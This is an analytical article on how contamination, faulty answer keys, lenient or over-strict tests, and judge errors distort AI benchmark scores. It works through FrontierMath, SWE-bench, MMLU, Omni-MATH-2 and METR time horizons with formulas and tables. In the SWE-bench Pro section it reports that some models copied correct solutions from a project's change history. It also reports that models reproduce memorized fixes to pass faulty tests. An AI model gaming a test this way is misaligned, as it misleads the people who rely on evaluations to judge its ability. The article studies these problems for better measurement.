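Most developers keep their training data secret, but the data for Olmo 3 is public, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search it directly for test material. They took 1% of the model's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each passage they computed an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches to each test item were real duplicates.

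The researchers found at least one near-equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of their set of harder competition problems from the site CodeForces. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because they searched only a sample of the data and the language model they used to identify duplicates missed some. Olmo's developers had tried to filter out test material, but when the researchers reproduced the standard filters, none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. Together, the filters removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

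To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. MuSR, whose questions require several steps of reasoning about a short story, has no natural duplicates in the data they searched.

| Benchmark | Score before | Extra training | Duplicated half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
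| MuSR | 66.0% | Near-equivalents | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Near-equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The MuSR result is the most striking because the half without duplicates improved as much as the half with them. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items barely changed the score, so topic alone doesn't explain the gain. The model did no better on a separate set of detective puzzles, which suggests shallow generalization, but it scored close to chance on those puzzles, so an improvement might not have shown up. Training on the near-equivalents of MBPP items also raised the score on another Python test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, the near-equivalents hardly helped,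 and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points. Part of the gains may come from the worked reasoning in the training examples, which came from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

These were high rates of contamination, so the researchers also tested a rate based on what they had found in real training data. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 of Olmo's training examples were duplicates of any given MBPP item, and applied that rate to half of the MuSR items. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were near-equivalents of those items. After ten passes through the data, scores on the other half of MuSR were higher than those of models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

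That effect is large, but it isn't an estimate for any published score. The rate was realistic for each item, but near-equivalents of one benchmark's items made up 5% of the training examples. Some of the Olmo gap also arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

The results also show that the simple formula can understate contamination. It needs another term, g, for the chance that training on some items rescues a failure on an item the model never saw:

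observed score = s + [k·r + (1 − k)·g]·(1 − s)

In the heavy-dose MuSR experiment with near-equivalents, r and g were both about 0.6. Someone comparing the seen items with the unseen ones would have found no gap and concluded that the test was uncontaminated, even though contamination had raised the whole score by 20 points. Splitting a benchmark by training cutoff makes the same comparison. A new parallel test has the same problem if the model has learned tricks that work on any test of that style.

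### Why nobody publishes the clean score

Calculating k requires the training data, and calculating r and g requires a copy of the model trained without the test material. For most leading models, outsiders have neither. Even with Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues added duplicates to existing models instead of repeating the original training without duplicates, which would have been far more expensive. A developer could retrain its own model without the test material, but it would have to pay for a second training run just to learn how much lower its score should be.

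Another option, which takes less work, is to search the training data and score the model only on items with no match. The search must catch near-equivalents, which standard filters rarely do, and this method still leaves out g. Developers and evaluators also disclose little about what they checked. Angulo and colleagues had coders examine 41 documents, mostly developers' releases and evaluation papers, and none covered all five forms of contamination in the team's classification. The coders often disagreed about individual entries, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

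*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's warning that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to test material in training. Such a warning gives readers a reason to distrust the scores but doesn't provide corrected ones.

### Private tests and problems with dates

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. If memorization were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, private ones should last longer, so this is weak evidence against blaming leaks for most high scores. It is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Saturation also doesn't measure how inflated a score is, since models that really get better at a task will saturate a private test as well.

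The study found that older benchmarks and those with fewer items were more saturated. The link with size comes partly from how the study measures saturation, which uses the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by an estimate of the sampling error. On the resulting index, where 1 means complete saturation, best and fifth-best scores of 90% and 88% give 0.96 for a benchmark with 400 items but 0.66 for one with 40,000.

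For some problems, contamination has a clear starting date. On 1 September 2026 the research organization Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution in August. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that solutions will eventually get into training data. Epoch AI plans to remove the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. It wouldn't need to rerun older models, because it has already recorded which problems they solved.

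This filter removes the most obvious kind of contamination, but it also puts older models at a disadvantage. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. If a future model's training data included those solutions, the filter would remove both problems, and Astra's score in the comparison would fall from 3% to zero. The comparison could still show whether the newer model solves problems that Astra couldn't.

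## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Maintainers can correct a wrong answer key or a badly worded question without retraining a model or searching its training data. Such corrections produced some of the largest revisions of 2026. They usually raise scores, whereas removing the effect of contamination would usually lower them. On the best-known programming benchmark, errors and contamination affect the same tasks.

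### The score ceiling

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's items is faulty. Let c be a model's score on the sound items, and let m be how often its response to a faulty item counts as correct anyway. Then:

observed score = (1 − e)·c + e·m

The score ceiling is the highest score a fully able model could earn, which is what the formula gives when c is 1. If such a model never matches a wrong key, the ceiling is 1 − e, or 80% when a fifth of the items are faulty.

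The observed score is e·(c − m) below c, so faulty items lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Here are four invented models, released one after another, on a benchmark where e is 20% and m is zero.

| Model | Score on sound items | Observed score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| B | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| C | 95% | 76% | 19 points |
| D | 99% | 79.2% | 19.8 points |

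From C to D, the failure rate on sound items falls from 5% to 1%, so D has almost nothing left to solve. The observed failure rate falls only from 24% to 20.8%. Someone who doesn't know about the faulty items will see progress slowing with a fifth of the benchmark still unsolved, and may conclude that the remaining items are too hard for current models.

If m is zero for every model, the faults shrink all scores by the same factor and do not change the ranking. But m can differ between models. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will match a wrong key a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the answer never will. A model that has memorized the key will match it every time. Some faulty tests also accept almost any response, which puts m close to 1 and raises scores.

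### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, should come close to the simple case where m is zero. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) puts the chance of guessing one correctly at less than 1%. The first version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 50 in Tier 4 (research mathematics).

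Estimates of how many problems were faulty were themselves revised several times. At the launch in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second-review study covered 35 problems, of which two had wrong reference answers and six lacked a necessary assumption. Two out of 35 is 6%, but with such a small sample, the true share with wrong answers could easily have been between 1% and 19%. Counting the missing assumptions as faults too would have given 23%, if no problem had both faults.

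In October 2025 Epoch AI gave the original estimate of FrontierMath's error rate as 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and used 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A later human review found more. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

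The low estimates had affected how people read the scores. The October 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which counted how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 any model had ever solved. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. The researcher also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Across all available runs, models had solved 165 problems, or 57%, and he guessed that the total would stay below 70% however many runs were added. After allowing 10% for errors, he concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

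The later error count leaves no room for that 20%. Version 2 changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. At most ten of those were public, so at least 118 were among the 290 private ones. If no model could pass a faulty problem, at least 118 of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty, and models had already solved nearly every sound problem at least once. More likely, models could still pass some faulty problems, for instance by working out what the author had meant. Either way, faults in the test caused at least part of the flattening that had looked like a limit on the models' ability.

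Epoch AI had already made smaller repairs, in which the type of fault determined what had to be redone. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two from January 2026. In one, the grading program was faulty, so staff regraded the stored answers and found that five model configurations had been right. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so staff corrected it and reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, two of which got it right. Each problem is worth 2.1 points on a set of 48, so GPT-5.2 Pro, which benefited from both repairs, gained about 4 points. Models at or below 10% could not gain from the second repair because staff did not rerun them.

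Version 2 needed new runs on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced it, reported higher scores across the board and a similar ranking. That is what the formula predicts when m is zero. The new leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, far above the old ceilings of 57% and 62%.

The size of the increase is harder to explain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) collected scores from before and after the change, mostly from secondary leaderboards. GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%. Only 62% of Tier 4 problems were sound, but dividing the old score by that share gives only 57%. The remaining 15 points are easier to explain by counting problems. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. Version 2 has 41 private problems, so all seven removed problems were private. The calculation below assumes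 that the 12 corrected problems were also private and that GPT-5.5 hadn't passed any faulty problem.

| Situation | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, as published | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| Seven problems removed | 17 of 41 | 41.5% |
| Corrected problems solved at the same rate as the unchanged ones | 24 of 41 | 58.5% |
| Every corrected problem solved | 29 of 41 | 70.7% |
| Version 2, as published | apparently 29 of 40 | 72.5% |

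GPT-5.5 would have had to solve all 12 corrected problems to reach 29 without doing better on the unchanged ones. This is possible if the corrected problems were easier than average. They may well have been, because the review was AI-assisted and a model is most likely to detect a wrong answer on a problem it can solve.

GPT-5.5 may also have been luckier the second time, or had better settings. The margin of error on the new score is 7.1 points, about three problems, and the old score was similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but only four problems were solved in both. As for settings, Epoch AI found in 2025 that giving GPT-5 ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) raised its score on Tiers 1–3 from 25% to 29%.

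The simple correction works well for Google's AI co-mathematician. It raises the system's score from 48% to 77%, close to the published version 2 score of 75.6%. But according to Digital Applied, the 48% came from a run without the computing limits applied to other models, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The two systems kept their order, although the gap between them shrank from about 13 points to 3.

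OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, so its models' scores could be contaminated. For Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems and three of the 28 others in its two runs. This small sample doesn't suggest that access helped.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, grades answers with automatic tests instead of an answer key, because its tasks have no single right answer. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before somebody fixed it, and has to write its own fix (a "patch"). The patch counts as correct if it passes tests from the original project, which the model never sees. Some tests check the new behavior and others check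 that everything else still works.

The project's developers wrote those tests to check one fix, and a different but equally good fix may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three of them reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

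GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, the formula would have given about 50%, so many of them must have been passable. This fits OpenAI's description of its filter as probably overzealous. The new set had a larger share of short tasks, which would have raised the score anyway, but OpenAI found that scores rose within each level of difficulty too. It also warned that some of the material was probably in models' training data, because the projects were public.

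By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It published the results in February as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

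The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the task description didn't mention. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gives the function another name, or does without it, fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The last 7 tasks had other faults.

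If the other 362 tasks are sound, 82 faulty tasks out of 500 mean that e is 16.4% and the ceiling is 83.6%. Those 362 tasks probably don't have overly strict tests, because o3 passed them consistently, but their tests could be too lenient. The slow progress looks quite fast when measured against this ceiling. A score of 74.9% is 90% of what was attainable, and 80.9% is 97%, so failures on the sound tasks would have fallen by two-thirds, from about 10% to 3%.

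However, this assumes that m is zero, and OpenAI had evidence that it wasn't. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly mentioned that a parameter of this name had been added in about version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI looked for more such knowledge by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short snippet of the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened, so the examples prove that the models had seen some of the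 material but don't show how much this raised their scores.

Memorization is especially useful on tasks with faulty tests. A good programmer who has never seen the original fix has little chance of choosing the name `get_annotation`, while a model that has memorized the fix will use it. Repairing the test would therefore raise an uncontaminated model's score but not a contaminated model's.

This makes the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% ambiguous. Six points is 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible ones. The newer models may have solved nearly all the remaining sound tasks, or they may have been no better on the sound tasks and remembered more of the original fixes. If the 31 tasks were all among the 82 faulty ones, m was 38% for GPT-5.2. A model with the same m and a score of 80.9% would have solved 89% of the sound tasks, compared with 97% for a model with an m of zero. OpenAI favored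 the second explanation and stopped reporting the benchmark. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, since earlier models may also have passed some of the faulty tasks.

For the same reason, a score above 83.6% wouldn't prove that the ceiling was wrong. A model that scored 90% would have passed 450 tasks. At most 418 tasks were sound, so at least 32 of those it passed would be faulty. The model might have remembered the fixes for these tasks or guessed the hidden requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, or the reviewers might have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

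Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them, and would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. Maintainers may reject a patch for reasons unrelated to whether it fixes the bug, so some of the rejected patches may have deserved to pass the tests. METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed and counted all others as rejected. It considered this assumption fairly reasonable, but OpenAI's audit suggests that some of the failed patches were good.

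### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Others were also switching. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would use the benchmark.

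Objections came within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, which found that the most common fault was lenient tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Other tests failed every correct solution. In one project, the "is not one of" operator had originally behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the project's tests from before the developers noticed the mistake. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

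In May, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. If these error rates applied equally to every task and model, a model that really solved a share c of the tasks would score:

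observed score = 0.76·c + 0.085·(1 − c)

The two errors cancel out when c is 26%. The benchmark overstates a model's ability when c is lower and understates it when c is higher. Measured progress over time would be about a third slower than actual progress.

Published scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The formula converts 23.3% to a true rate of 22%, but 80.3% to an impossible 106%. So either the 30 tasks were unrepresentative, or the best later models passed faulty tests more often than the models in Datacurve's audit did.

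OpenAI then audited the benchmark itself and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) dates to July. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one in detail, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers assessed each task and were stricter. The first two rows of figures in the table are OpenAI's, and the rest are derived from them.

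| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with lenient tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling if no broken task is passable | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Ceiling if the lenient tasks always pass | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Fewest broken tasks that a model scoring 80.3% passed | 56 | 105 |

OpenAI summarized this as about 30% broken tasks. Some of those tasks were counted as broken because their tests are too lenient, which doesn't stop a model from passing, so the ceiling on scores is between 75% and 77% rather than 70%. That is close to the 76% implied by Datacurve's rejection rate. The best score was higher still. To reach it, a model that solved every sound task and passed every lenient one would also have had to pass 26 to 36 tasks that reviewers considered broken in some other way. The ceiling might be even lower, because neither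 set of reviewers examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the correct solution from a project's change history. Such copying can raise m on faulty tasks and c on sound ones without reflecting programming ability. Testers can prevent it. In its own runs of the older benchmark, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes all history after the date of the original bug report.

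When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. Part of the change may be due to DeepSWE's different tasks, but copying by only some models would also distort a ranking. FrontierMath's errors, by contrast, seem to have affected all models in roughly the same way.

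OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and didn't name a replacement. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish the task-by-task labels from either audit. Readers therefore know roughly how many tasks are broken but can't correct the published scores. If the labels were public, anyone who had kept a model's results could rescore them on the sound tasks alone, as people can now compare models on the corrected FrontierMath. Ganhotra also quotes the release notes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which the developers warned about memorization but kept the scores.

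### MMLU and Omni-MATH-2

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies and looked for questions where all 12 chose the same answer but the key listed a different one. They found 69, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The researchers could settle 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. One question was about the import of a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both American net exports and GDP would fall, but all 12 models answered that GDP would stay the same.

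Correcting these keys would raise every model's score by the same 1.1 points, because the method selects questions on which the models agree. The method can't find the errors that might change a ranking, because on those questions some models match the wrong key and others don't. It also misses most errors overall. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 of the keys, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. If the method also catches 40% of unknown errors, the 63 confirmed ones would be part of a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions. The true number could be higher, since the errors that experts spot are probably also the ones that models agree on.

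Sometimes a response is marked wrongly even though the reference answer is right. Omni-MATH has 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions, and a language model judges whether each response is equivalent to the reference answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual revision called Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice, and the team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that no judge of this kind could mark properly. Some of these asked for a proof, although the reference answer was only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". Others were missing a figure. When GPT-5 correctly answered that it couldn't work out a perimeter without the drawing, the judge marked the response wrong.

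The researchers then had five models answer the 4,181 remaining problems and scored the same answers with two judges, the original Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored three models 6.7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and the other two slightly higher. A faulty judge therefore doesn't shrink all scores by the same factor. The formula would need a different e for each model, depending on how often that model writes answers in a form the judge fails to recognize.

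Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges had disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. After excluding 14 cases with a faulty problem or reference answer, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it hadn't recognized that two expressions were equal. But GPT-5 mini, the better judge, could make a wrong key more harmful. In one of the 14 cases, the reference answer listed four pairs of numbers and GPT-5 had correctly given a more general solution. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to treat the reference answer as correct and marked GPT-5 wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted the answer.

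## A worked case: METR's time horizons

Changing the judge in Omni-MATH-2 affected only which answers counted as correct. METR's time horizon also depends on pass-or-fail decisions, but it combines them with human working times and a fitted curve, and each of these can be revised. In 2026 METR changed some of them and tested alternatives to others. Outsiders have also been able to redo the calculation because METR publishes data from its runs.

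### From runs to a time horizon

If two professionals finish a task in 2 hours and 8 hours, METR records the task's length as the geometric mean, 4 hours. It leaves out anyone who failed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates for those. Both kinds of length are rough. In a March 2026 note on its statistical choices, METR calculated that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

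METR then fits a curve to each model's results. It assumes that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, depend on the task's length t in this way:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. The 50% horizon is therefore h. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, and solving for t gives:

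80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For any other success rate p, the 1/4 becomes (1 − p)/p. A program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected curve has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.59. It implies these success rates:

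| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is shallow enough that making a task ten times as long divides the odds of success by only about four, which is why the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon. Both horizons come from the same h and β, so they aren't separate measurements. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

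METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with other tasks. A program draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results give the interval, which is 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval accounts for luck in the runs and in the choice of tasks, but it does not account for errors in the human times or the shape of the curve.

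### New tasks in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the larger task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring had errors. That leaves 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR's table of changes gives the old and new estimates for seven models. The last two columns below are natural logarithms, which are used later in the regression.

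| Model | Original (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change | Log of original | Log revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 2.14 | −0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 4.03 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 4.45 | +0.16 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 4.54 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 4.93 | +0.44 |
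| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 5.67 | +0.10 |

Time horizon estimates fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR reused the original figures for the oldest models.

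Six of the seven new figures lie inside the original 95% intervals, as does the new doubling time. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Falling inside the intervals is only limited reassurance because, as METR notes for the doubling time, they describe what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks were the same, so a revision that spans much of an interval is large.

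METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on both task sets with both programs, so the two changes can be separated (time horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
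| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks account for all of o3's increase, since the new software slightly lowered its time horizon on the old tasks. Either change alone cut GPT-4o's time horizon by a third. METR found that both models did significantly better on the old tasks under Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. The software therefore accounted for only a small part of the revision for most models, but not for all of them. It can't explain the fall in the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR tested that version on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was withdrawn.

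### The regression on METR's pairs

Seven models have two estimates each, which makes the test for news and noise possible. The logs of the original estimates average 3.92. Multiplying each model's difference from that average by its log revision and adding the products gives 3.37, and the squared differences add up to 12.91. The slope of the log revisions against the logs of the original estimates is therefore 3.37/12.91, or +0.26, with a standard error of 0.07. The slope against the logs of the new estimates is +0.22, with a standard error of 0.04.

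Noise should give a negative slope in the first regression, and news should give zero. The actual slope is positive, and both slopes are more than three standard errors from zero, so the revision fits neither pure case and looks more like a stretched scale. If one model's original time horizon was twice another's, its new horizon tends to be 2.4 times the other's (2 to the power 1.26). A stretch of that size would also shorten the doubling time from 165 days to 131 (165/1.26). METR's figure is also 131 days, but the exact match is partly luck because METR fitted its two trends to different sets of models.

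Seven points are very weak evidence, though, and the slope depends almost entirely on two of them, the two versions of GPT-4. Without them it is +0.03 with a standard error of 0.14, which is compatible with news, with moderate noise or with a stretch as large as before. The two versions are also closely related, so they are hardly independent evidence. Adding GPT-4o as an eighth pair, at 9.2 and about 5 minutes, gives a slope of +0.27. But GPT-4o is another old OpenAI model with a time horizon under ten minutes, and there is nothing between those three models and Sonnet 3.7 at 56 minutes, so the regression is in effect comparing one group of old models with one group of newer ones.

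A positive slope in both regressions could also come from repairing faulty tasks, without any change in definition, because faults lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. METR did repair some scoring errors, but such repairs would not normally lower GPT-4's score. METR's own account is better evidence for a changed definition. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better task set.

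### The penalty on steep curves

The correction of 3 March 2026 involved no new tasks or runs. METR's program should have chosen the curve with the highest log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the curve makes the observed results. Instead, it had been maximizing:

10 × log-likelihood − β²

Statisticians often add such a penalty to stop a curve from following chance patterns too closely. Here it was unnecessary, and it made every curve a little too flat by pulling β toward zero.

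Whether a flatter curve raises or lowers the 50% horizon depends on how long the tasks are relative to that horizon. The curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so flattening it roughly rotates it about a point in the middle of the data. Suppose that point is at one hour for two invented models, a strong one that passes 75% of one-hour tasks and a weak one that passes 25%. Suppose also that the penalty lowers β from 0.60 to 0.55.

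| | Strong model, 50% horizon | Strong model, 80% horizon | Weak model, 50% horizon | Weak model, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 57 seconds |
| With the penalty | 7.4 hours | 36 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 39 seconds |

The strong model's curve crosses 50% to the right of the turning point, at a length longer than most tasks in the set. Flattening the curve moves that crossing further right, here by 18%. The weak model's curve is already below 50% at one hour, so flattening moves its crossing left. METR's real results follow this pattern. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, and Opus 4.5's by only about 8%.

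The penalty raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which also made progress look faster than it was. METR used it for both the original estimates and version 1.1, so it affected the 165-day and 131-day doubling times alike. It doesn't explain the difference between them or the slope in the regression.

### Other curves and noisy task lengths

After finding one mistake, the METR researcher who wrote the March note looked for other choices that might affect the estimates. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. When he changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

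This happens because the fit heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A steep curve would predict almost certain success on a two-minute task, so a single failure there would count strongly against it. The fitted curve is therefore flatter. For a model near the top of the task set, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so failures on trivial tasks can make the model appear able to do longer ones.

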